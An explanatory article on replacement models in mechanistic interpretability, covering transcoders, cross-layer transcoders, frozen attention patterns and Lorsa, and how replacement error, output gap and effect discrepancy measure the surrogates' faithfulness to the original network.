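# Replacement models in interpretability: substituting readable surrogates for attention and MLP sublayers, and measuring how far their causal effects differ from the original's

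## What is a replacement model, and why would anyone use one?

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the parts for approximations that people can read. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Developers choose how a language model learns, but nobody writes the procedure it ends up with, which is stored in a vast set of learned numbers that are hard to read. Researchers therefore trace how the more readable copy gets from a prompt to its next word, and report what they find as a fact about the original.

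The risk lies in that last step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use their copy as a proxy and warn that it may rely on different mechanisms from the network it imitates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens the copy to a model organism in biology, because what one learns is initially about the copy. How much of it also applies to the original depends on how closely the two networks agree, which can be measured in more than one way.

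### The two sublayers of a transformer layer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, that the rest of the network reads from and adds to.

A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two sublayers. The attention block moves information between token positions. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. If x is the residual stream on its way into a layer, the layer computes

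x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities for the next token. There are variants. In the Pythia models, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note, both sublayers work from the same x.

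Each sublayer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A researcher can replace one sublayer with another function that has the same kind of input and output, and the rest of the model will still run. The equations leave out a step that makes the sum slightly less simple than it looks. Each sublayer first normalises its input, which involves dividing it by a number that depends on the input itself.

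Attention blocks split further into heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two separable jobs. Its query and key matrices, the QK part, determine where the head looks: for each position i they produce a set of weights Aᵢⱼ over the positions j up to and including i, the attention pattern. Its output and value matrices, the OV part, determine what the head copies from there. The head's output at position i is

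Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where W is the product of the output and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment to show why the split is useful. Run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run each head is a linear function of the residual stream, and linear functions are easy to take apart. The price is that a fixed pattern leaves unexplained why the head looked where it did.

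An MLP block has the form W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of the middle vector, σ(W₁x + b₁), are the block's neurons. The block would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing.

### Why neurons are hard to read

Many don't. Neurons often respond to several concepts that have no evident connection, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French". In a sparse approximation, the word also means one of its units.)

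*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two features, u and v, are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and both are stored in a single number, h = u − v. As long as at most one feature is present, max(h, 0) recovers u and max(−h, 0) recovers v. When both are present, h is 0, so both are wrongly read as absent. But if each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, they appear together on only one in ten thousand. When a network has many rare features, storing them together can therefore be worth the occasional error.

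However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored along perpendicular directions, rotating those directions by 45 degrees makes both features show up in both neurons, even though the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Not everyone accepts that neurons are uninterpretable, either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the strongest activations of individual neurons are about as interpretable as those of learned features, but that neurons did noticeably worse once the comparison included their weaker activations.

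### Rewriting an activation and rewriting a computation

The standard response to polysemanticity is to learn a better set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector h from inside the network and re-expresses it through a much wider vector z, most of whose entries are zero:

z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Researchers train the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c so that ĥ is close to h while few entries of z are active at a time. Each entry of z is a feature, and many of these features have recognisable meanings. An SAE therefore gives a readable description of what the network represents at one point, but it doesn't explain how the network got from one such point to the next.

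Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature that an SAE finds after an MLP block. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames, before the block, helps activate it. We can't tell from that experiment whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether there are prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one is not. The path between the two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input.

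A surrogate is a readable function that replaces a sublayer. The main kind for MLP blocks is the transcoder, a wide, sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. It can use the same arithmetic as an SAE, which is instead trained to reconstruct its own input. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another. At the same token position, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its write direction with the later feature's read direction. That dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, which is a large part of why researchers use transcoders. When surrogates replace the MLPs, and attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, the result is a network of sparse features whose direct influences on one another add up.

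As Shi and colleagues state, the fixed number describes the surrogate, and it describes the original model only to the extent that the surrogate and the sublayer agree. The derivation does not bound how much their disagreement could distort the influences that researchers read from the surrogate.

The field uses the term more loosely than this. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, counts both SAEs and transcoders as "interpretable replacement networks". The distinction is worth keeping because only a surrogate is meant to redo a step of the model's computation.

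Researchers were studying simpler stand-ins for neural networks before transformers existed. In the 1990s they extracted finite-state automata, simple machines that step between a limited number of states, from recurrent neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, see a similarity between that work and today's search for circuits in language models. Causal abstraction later formally defined when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Others had already suggested transcoders when Dunefsky and colleagues developed them in 2024 into a method for tracing circuits, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced the MLPs throughout an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with features that each write to several layers, but left the attention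 blocks in place. By 2026 the approach had spread to open models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, compares transcoder-based replacement models at four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Interventions and causal effects

Finding a feature that is active on a prompt does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on neurons that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model barely relied on its neuron.

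To learn what a component does, researchers intervene on the network by changing a value partway through a run and letting the rest of the computation continue. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching overwrites a value with one recorded on a different prompt. Steering pushes the network along a chosen direction or multiplies a feature's activation by some factor. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the final digit 6, and the model's output changed from 95 to 98, with high confidence.

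The causal effect of an intervention is the difference between a run with it and a run without it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the logit for "basketball" is 9.0, and ablating a "Michael Jordan" feature lowers it to 6.5. The effect of the ablation on that logit is 6.5 − 9.0 = −2.5.

The feature exists only in the surrogate, so researchers can't switch it off in the original network. They can instead subtract the vector that the feature would have written from the original sublayer's output. Setting the feature to zero in the replacement model removes the same vector, so the effects of the two interventions can be compared. Suppose this takes the replacement model from 8.9 to 8.2, an effect of −0.7. The two models looked almost identical on the unaltered prompt, but someone who studied only the replacement model would report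 less than a third of the feature's effect in the original.

### Error, gap and discrepancy

Some notation helps to keep the comparisons apart. Let f be a sublayer of the original model, g its surrogate, and x an input to both. The replacement error is

e(x) = f(x) − g(x)

which is a vector, one for every token position and every replaced sublayer. Researchers usually report its squared length as a fraction of the variance in f's output, so that 0 means a perfect copy.

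The output gap is how far the next-token predictions of the original model and the replacement model differ when every surrogate is running. A common measure is top-token agreement, the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. Another is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the original's probability for each token to the replacement's, weighted by the original's probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical.

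The effect discrepancy is an intervention's effect in the original model minus the matching intervention's effect in the replacement model. In the basketball example it is −2.5 − (−0.7) = −1.8, although the two models' logits differ by only 0.1 without the intervention.

*Circuit Tracing* reports a figure for each.

| Quantity | What is compared | Result from Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
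| Replacement error | A sublayer and its surrogate, on the same input | About 11.5% after normalisation, averaged over layers |
| Output gap | The next-token predictions of the two whole models | Same top token on 50% of prompts |
| Effect discrepancy | The changes that matching interventions cause in each model | One layer later: cosine similarity about 0.8, normalised squared error about 0.4 |

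The error and agreement figures come from the largest set of surrogates for the 18-layer model. Cosine similarity ranges from −1, when two changes point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Ameisen and colleagues obtained the 50% figure using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out tokens that are trivially easy to predict. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 98.7% agreement for its smallest model, but with different surrogates and prompts, so comparing the two percentages is little help in judging which replacement model is the better copy.

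The three quantities are distinct, and the evidence suggests that a small replacement error does not guarantee good results on the other two. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a surrogate for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and passing the result through one learned linear map. Its replacement error was substantially larger than that of the transcoders they compared it with, but its output gap, measured by KL divergence, was smaller. They concluded that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

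A replacement model can also have an output gap of zero and still show an effect discrepancy. The effect figures in the table come from a local replacement model, which is built for a single prompt and stores corrections that make its outputs on that prompt exactly equal to the original's. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the two models, they responded differently, and the differences grew considerably over the layers after the perturbation.

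## How is an MLP sublayer replaced, and how well does the swapped model predict?

The corrections in a local replacement model hide how well the surrogates do on their own. To measure that, researchers leave out the corrections, replace every MLP with a surrogate and compare the predictions with the original model's. Some replaced models predict almost as well as the original, and others do much worse. The results depend heavily on how many MLPs the researchers replace and what they count as a match.

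### The transcoder and its training loss

The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained is itself an MLP, with one very wide hidden layer. For an input x it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

g(x) = Dz + c

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each row of E is one feature's read direction, and the matching column of D is its write direction. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, which applies transcoders to an image generator, used 49,152 features for inputs with 3,072 entries.

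To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large amount of data and record what goes into the MLP and what comes out. They then adjust E, D, b and c to minimise

‖f(x) − g(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over the recorded inputs. The left-hand term is the squared replacement error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty: ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations, and λ is a constant that the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the error larger, so an MLP has a whole family of possible transcoders, each with a different error.

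The penalty introduces some error. Suppose a single feature has a write vector of length 1 and an ideal activation of a. The loss at activation z is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The trained activation is therefore too small by λ/2, and more training doesn't correct it. A second problem is that doubling a feature's write vector and halving its activation halves the penalty without changing the output. Mazur and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every write vector to length 1 after each training step.

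Later designs replace ReLU with functions that control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold θ, leaves activations above θ unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, combined TopK with a skip connection, an extra matrix S that acts directly on the input:

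g(x) = D TopK(Ex + b) + Sx + c

They found that the skip connection improved the approximation without lowering the features' interpretability scores. However, those scores don't cover the skip term Sx, which adds a dense linear function of the input to every output, so part of the surrogate's computation is no longer sparse.

### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Number the layers from 1 to L, and let xᵢ be the residual stream where the features of layer i read. The CLT computes

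zᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼz₁ + D₂ⱼz₂ + … + Dⱼⱼzⱼ

where ŷⱼ is its approximation to yⱼ, the output of the original MLP at layer j. Training minimises the sum over all layers of

‖yⱼ − ŷⱼ‖² + λ Σ tanh(s‖w‖a)

The inner sum runs over the features that read at that layer. For each feature, a is the activation, w is all its write vectors joined end to end, and s is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so increasing the activation of a clearly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total is therefore close to a count of active features, and it pushes strong activations down much less than ‖z‖₁ does. Because a is multiplied by ‖w‖, halving a and doubling w leaves the product unchanged, so training can't lower the penalty that way.

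Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) write across layers mainly because models write the same information more than once. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks what earlier layers wrote, so later layers have to write information again to keep it legible. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain containing only Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The collapsed version is much easier to read, although the original model may well have gone through those seven steps.

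A CLT needs more decoder matrices than separate transcoders, which need one per layer, or L in total. In a CLT, the features of layer 1 need L decoders, those of layer 2 need L − 1, and so on down to 1 for the last layer, which adds up to L(L + 1)/2. The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers and 153 decoders.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used the open-source library *CLT-Forge* to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with 16 layers. The CLT has 136 decoders, each with 65,536 × 2,048 entries. Together the decoders hold about 18 billion numbers, while the model has roughly one billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

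Ameisen and colleagues nonetheless found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders trained with the same amount of compute, depending on the metric. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer features.

In all of these losses, the target is the output of each MLP, not the whole model's prediction, even though the copy has to get that prediction right. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching the original at every layer makes the copy more likely to work in the same way. However, the training does not reward the surrogates for working well together.

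### A forward pass with every MLP swapped

Once the surrogates are trained, a run of the full replacement model goes as follows.

1. The model turns the tokens into vectors exactly as the original does.
2. At each layer, the original attention block runs on the current residual stream. It computes its attention patterns afresh, since nothing is frozen.
3. The surrogate reads the residual stream and computes the activations of that layer's features.
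4. The surrogate's output goes into the residual stream in place of the MLP's. In a CLT, this output includes what features from earlier layers write to the current one. The original MLP doesn't run.
5. After the last layer, the original final matrix turns the residual stream into logits.

At the first swapped MLP, the input is still exactly what the original would have received. The surrogate's output is slightly off, and that error stays in the residual stream. The next attention block reads the altered stream, and may attend to different positions as a result. The second surrogate then receives an input x̃₂ that differs from the original x₂. With per-layer transcoders, the difference between the original MLP's output and the surrogate's is now

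f₂(x₂) − g₂(x̃₂) = [f₂(x₂) − f₂(x̃₂)] + [f₂(x̃₂) − g₂(x̃₂)]

The left-hand bracket is inherited error, the change in output that even the original MLP would produce on the altered input. The right-hand bracket is fresh error, which the surrogate makes on an input that the original model did not produce. Researchers trained the surrogate only on activations from the original model, so they have less reason to expect it to be accurate here. A JumpReLU threshold can increase this error, because a small shift in the input can switch a feature on or off, changing its activation by at least θ.

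The usual replacement error, f₂(x₂) − g₂(x₂), is measured on the original model's activations and equals neither of the bracketed terms. A published error of 11.5% therefore describes each surrogate's error when all the sublayers before it are original, which is true only of the first surrogate when the replacement model runs.

Suppose each of 17 surrogates adds one unit of error, all in the same direction. The total is 17 units if the layers pass earlier error on unchanged, and about 40 if each layer amplifies it by 10%. Real errors partly cancel, and some layers may dampen them, so these numbers only illustrate how errors could build up. A CLT can both increase and reduce this buildup. A wrong activation at layer 1 directly affects every later output, but later outputs also draw on early features, whose inputs have accumulated less error.

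### What the metrics measure

The standard measure of replacement error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), also called normalised error:

FVU = Σ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − m‖²

The sums run over test inputs, and m is the MLP's average output. A surrogate that always outputs m has an FVU of 1, and a worse surrogate can score above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski got an FVU above 1 when they kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B, without any further adjustment. Some papers report 1 − FVU instead, calling it "explained variance" or R².

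L0 is the average number of features active on a token. An FVU means little without the L0, because a surrogate can nearly always reduce its error by using more features, which makes the surrogate harder to read.

For the output gap, the formula for the KL divergence is

KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

where P(t) and Q(t) are the original's and the replacement's probabilities for token t. The KL divergence and top-token agreement can rank the same models differently. Suppose only two next tokens are possible. If the original gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the replacement gives 0.4 and 0.6, the top token has changed, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the original gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the replacement gives 0.55 and 0.45, the top token is the same, and the KL divergence is about 0.29. Top-token agreement counts the first of these as a failure and the second as a success,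 although the second replacement model has moved much further from the original.

A third measure is the increase in loss. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced a single MLP with its transcoder, measured the model's next-token loss on a large dataset and subtracted the original model's loss. Their transcoders did at least as well as SAEs with similar sparsity. This test is less demanding than a full swap because every other sublayer is still the original. It also compares the predictions with the text rather than with the original model's predictions, so a replacement model could match the original's loss while making different mistakes.

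### Full swaps in language models

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 active features per token, and the 11.5% error already quoted. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an L0 of 235, yet its error was almost twice as high, at 21.7%. Part of the error in both cases comes from aiming for an L0 in the low hundreds, which the researchers chose because it gave them graphs they could interpret.

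The largest 18-layer CLT's 50% top-token agreement was measured on filtered prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out the tokens that the original model was most confident about, which are presumably the easiest to match, and the ones it got wrong, some of which are probably among the hardest. These exclusions push the figure in opposite directions, so it is hard to say what it would be on unfiltered text. Barez and colleagues cite it in their 2026 survey as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection, which a reader could easily take to mean half of all ordinary text.

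With the same total number of features, per-layer transcoders matched the original model's top token less often than CLTs did. They also did worse on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than a baseline that kept the MLP's own neurons and set weak activations to zero, but that result now looks less secure, given how well Shabalin and Piotrowski's adjusted neurons did on KL divergence.

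*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports losses for a full swap with per-layer transcoders in a version of Pythia-410M that predicts cell types. The original model's validation loss was 2.48. It rose to 4.63 with a transcoder in place of every MLP, and to 12.67 with no MLPs at all. The transcoders thus recovered 79% of the gap between having no MLPs and having the original ones. But if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the swap reduced the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token by a factor of more than eight. Removing every MLP raises the loss so much that a replacement can recover most of the gap and still predict poorly.

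Researchers have released many surrogates for open models, but the published figures do not always include an output gap. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 (an FVU of about 0.2 to 0.3) and a "replacement score" of 0.8. This score measures how much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through features rather than error nodes, so it does not show how often the uncorrected model would choose the same token as the original. They tried training on the score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

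Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated 13 open transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Quality varied, and they described the ones for Qwen 3 4B as weak. They also added terms, including a skip connection, to their pruned-neuron surrogate for Gemma 3 4B. This lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. If a release gives only a reconstruction error, readers therefore can't tell how the model behaves with its surrogates running.

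### Where the errors build up: vision transformers

Vision experiments show more clearly how errors accumulate, because researchers have varied which layers they replace. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for two versions of CLIP. Both versions use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They also have a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. CLIP can classify an image by finding the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

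They replaced the last two MLPs, then the last five, the last nine and all twelve. The table gives the percentage of images that ViT-B/32, the model with fewer tokens, classified correctly when the TopK surrogates (k = 128) processed every token.

| Dataset | Original | Last 2 | Last 5 | Last 9 | All 12 | All 12, per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.20 | 62.08 | 54.84 | 51.12 | 53.89 |
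| COCO | 43.12 | 43.10 | 43.10 | 41.34 | 39.12 | 39.54 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.58 | 80.44 | 75.36 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Replacing the last five MLPs had almost no effect, and the damage came from replacing earlier ones. This happened even though the CLT copied the early layers more accurately than some later layers. On CIFAR-100, its R² was at least 0.96 at the first layer and dipped to about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0), most of which are among the last five. An error in an early layer passes through more of the network, which seems to matter more here than the error's initial size.

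Another possible reason is that late changes to the patches have few attention blocks left to carry them to the class token. Consistent with this, when Chatzoudis and colleagues used the surrogates only for the class token, they could replace all twelve MLPs and accuracy stayed at 61.74% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that this token is robust because it draws on many layers. It also helps that the patches still went through the original MLPs, so the attention blocks kept supplying the class token with nearly correct information.

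Between models, the one with the smaller replacement error lost less accuracy after a full swap. On ImageNet-100, the JumpReLU CLT had an R² of 0.95 on ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches, and 0.90 on ViT-B/32. A full swap lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and 8.8 on ViT-B/32. Replacement error predicted accuracy less reliably among surrogates for the same model. On COCO, the ViT-B/32 variant with the largest error kept slightly more accuracy after a full swap than the variant with the smallest.

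The results also differ from those in the 18-layer language model, where CLTs had an advantage over per-layer transcoders. In the full swap here, the per-layer transcoders did slightly better on all three datasets, though the gap on COCO is under half a point and Chatzoudis and colleagues regard the two as very similar.

Accuracy is a weak test of how closely a replacement model matches the original. When surrogates replaced the last five MLPs, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 61.65% to 62.08%. A faithful copy would reproduce the original's mistakes too, so the rise means the replacement model changed at least some answers. Accuracy alone cannot show how many.

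### Errors that pass through the model several times

In image generators, errors can also compound from one step to the next. FLUX.1 [schnell], the model that Mazur and colleagues studied, turns noise into an image in four steps. The whole transformer runs at each step, and its output becomes part of the next step's input, so an error in the first step can affect the other three.

The model begins with 19 blocks that process image and text in separate streams, each with its own MLP. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each MLP in the first 16 blocks. They left the other three blocks unchanged, along with 38 later blocks that process both streams together, so most of the network's blocks were still the original. The transcoders' normalised errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 in the image stream and from 0.001 to 0.011 in the text stream.

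The MLP's inputs change a great deal between steps, so each transcoder also received the step number. When the researchers retrained the layer-6 text transcoder without the step number, its error roughly doubled, while the error of the image transcoders they tested barely changed. A surrogate's accuracy can depend heavily on having information about the kind of input it receives. This is some reason to worry about the unfamiliar inputs in a full swap.

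They then ran all 32 transcoders at once on 512 prompts, without corrections, and compared the results in latent space, the compressed form that the model decodes into an image.

| Metric, replacement against original | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Latent cosine similarity | 0.7839 | 0.7960 |
| Latent mean squared error | 0.4786 | 0.4313 |

A cosine similarity of 0.78 between two vectors of equal length means that the squared distance between them is about 43% of either one's squared length. This is more than the normalised error of any single transcoder, as we would expect if errors compound. In the sample images, the replacement model kept the overall composition, the placement of objects and the style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, which may be reasonable for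 questions about which objects appear and where. A useful baseline for the 0.78 would be the score for two images that the original model makes from the same prompt but different starting noise.

### Running a transcoder from written descriptions

The surrogates described so far are all numerical. Researchers usually call a feature readable if someone can describe in words when it is active. Paulo and Belrose tested whether such descriptions are good enough to run the model on.

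Paulo and Belrose replaced the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia 160M with a skip transcoder that had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. This raised the model's loss to that of an earlier version that had seen only 25% of the training data. The increase is smaller than that figure suggests, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later on. But it came from replacing just one MLP in a small model, and it led them to keep the other original MLPs.

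Next, a language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, based on passages where the feature was active. Llama 3 8B Instruct then used each description to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the feature would be on the last token of a new passage. The researchers rescaled each feature's predictions so their distribution resembled that of its real activations. They then fed the 32 largest predictions to the transcoder's decoder in place of the encoder's output.

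The resulting loss matched that of a version trained on 10 to 15% of the data. That loss was barely better than the loss from setting the output to zero, which requires no descriptions. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had hardly been trained.

The main problem was false positives. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active, so a predictor that correctly rules out 99% of the inactive ones still marks more than 300 of them as active, about ten times the number that should be. The descriptions ruled out only about 80% on average, which would leave more than 6,000 features wrongly active. Rescaling removed many of these, but it also switched off features that should have been on.

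The experiment covers a single layer and uses very short descriptions and a fairly small model to make the predictions. Paulo and Belrose also had to estimate the rescaling from a limited sample. When they used the empirical distribution instead, the rewritten model did beat the one with a zeroed output. They expect a larger sample would also have helped, but 10,000 prompts had already required 327 million predictions.

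## How is attention replaced, and what is lost when it is only frozen?

In a full swap, the original attention blocks recompute their patterns. Researchers tracing how a model reached one particular output usually freeze the patterns at their values from the original model's run instead, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. Freezing adds no error on that prompt, but the replacement model loses any effect that works by changing where a head attends.

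### How freezing makes influence linear

Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in all their attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly tokens, active features and possible next tokens, and its edges give the direct influence of one node on another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same method with per-layer transcoders. Both studies also freeze the numbers that normalisation divides by.

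The advantage is that direct influences between features then add up. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that one forward and one backward pass through the model are therefore enough to find and evaluate a circuit.

A prompt with two tokens, "Sally" and "Aunt", shows how this works. (The numbers are invented.) Consider one head at the second position, which puts a weight of A₂₁ on "Sally" and the rest on "Aunt". A "Sally" feature is active on the first token, with activation a and write direction d. A "say Sally" feature on the second token reads along direction r. Through this head, the first feature contributes

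a · A₂₁ · (rᵀWd)

to the second, where W is again the product of the head's output and value matrices. If a = 2, A₂₁ = 0.8 and rᵀWd = 0.5, the contribution is 0.8. With A₂₁ frozen, doubling the activation doubles the contribution, and the contributions of other features simply add to it. A single number therefore describes the edge.

But the weight of 0.8 has its own causes. The head computes a score for each token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose the scores are 1.39 for "Sally" and 0 for "Aunt", which gives weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, and that all of the 1.39 comes from another feature on the "Sally" token, "name of an aunt", whose write direction affects the head's scores but isn't copied by W. Without that feature, both scores are 0, both weights are 0.5, and the "Sally" feature contributes only 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

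| Change to the model | Input to "say Sally", patterns recomputed | Input to "say Sally", patterns frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Double the "Sally" feature | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Remove "name of an aunt" | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The "name of an aunt" feature accounts for more than a third of the input to "say Sally", but it has no effect in the frozen copy, so the attribution graph has no edge between them. The middle row is a best case because it assumes that the "Sally" feature does not influence the scores. If it did, doubling the feature would also change A₂₁, and the true effect would no longer be proportional.

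Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in one of their graphs. Their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but in the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. They think the word mainly affects attention patterns.

Their intervention experiments couldn't settle the question, because they kept attention patterns fixed in the original model as well when perturbing it. If a feature acts only through attention patterns, such an experiment finds no effect in either model, so the two appear to agree. The experiments therefore test how information moves along given attention patterns, but can't detect errors about how those patterns arise.

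### Two prompts where the graph leaves out the answer

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention patterns weren't central to the computation. They also found many prompts where the patterns were central, and considered their graphs for those prompts "essentially useless". They describe two of them in detail.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small attention-only models do this with induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. An earlier head marks "Sally" as a token that came after "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head gives a high weight to tokens with that mark and copies them. The graph for Haiku contains edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. It shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier,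 but not why the model chose "Sally" over other earlier words, such as "visiting" and "sad". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as a step backwards, since older methods had already explained induction.

In the other prompt, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", and to the token "B" itself. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, which is the only difficult part of the task.

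Investigating by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They guessed that the final position attends to whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature and copies that option's letter. Alternatively, they suggested, the model might tag "B" and "1945" with a shared label and use the label to locate "B". The graph cannot distinguish these explanations because they differ in why heads attend where they do, which the graph does not show.

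### Features for what attention writes

One way to make attention more readable is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention block. The block still runs as before, so the autoencoder doesn't replace it.

An attention block's output is a sum over heads and source tokens, which makes these features easy to trace back one step. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, give the decomposition. Leaving out offsets and thresholds, a feature with read direction r has the activation

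fᵢ = Σⱼ Σₕ r · oᵢⱼʰ

at position i, where oᵢⱼʰ is the part of head h's output that came from token j. A researcher can see from this which tokens supplied the feature. If several heads supplied it, though, there are several attention patterns to explain.

Attention-output SAEs have practical problems too. In those trained by He and colleagues, most features were inactive despite a search for better training settings, so most of the computation was wasted. At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, considered adding attention-output SAE features to transcoder-based graphs. Errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers, and error nodes dominated the attributions.

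### Lorsa: a surrogate for the attention block

He and colleagues developed a true surrogate, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which predicts an attention block's output from its input. It replaces the block's few heads with thousands of much simpler ones, of which only a small number are active on each token. Each Lorsa head has query and key matrices, from which it computes an attention pattern Aᵢⱼ in the usual way, so nothing is frozen. What it copies is a single number:

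vⱼ = w · xⱼ

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here w is the head's read direction, u is its single write direction, and zᵢ is its activation at position i. The surrogate's output at position i is the sum of zᵢu over the K heads with the largest activations there. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original block's.

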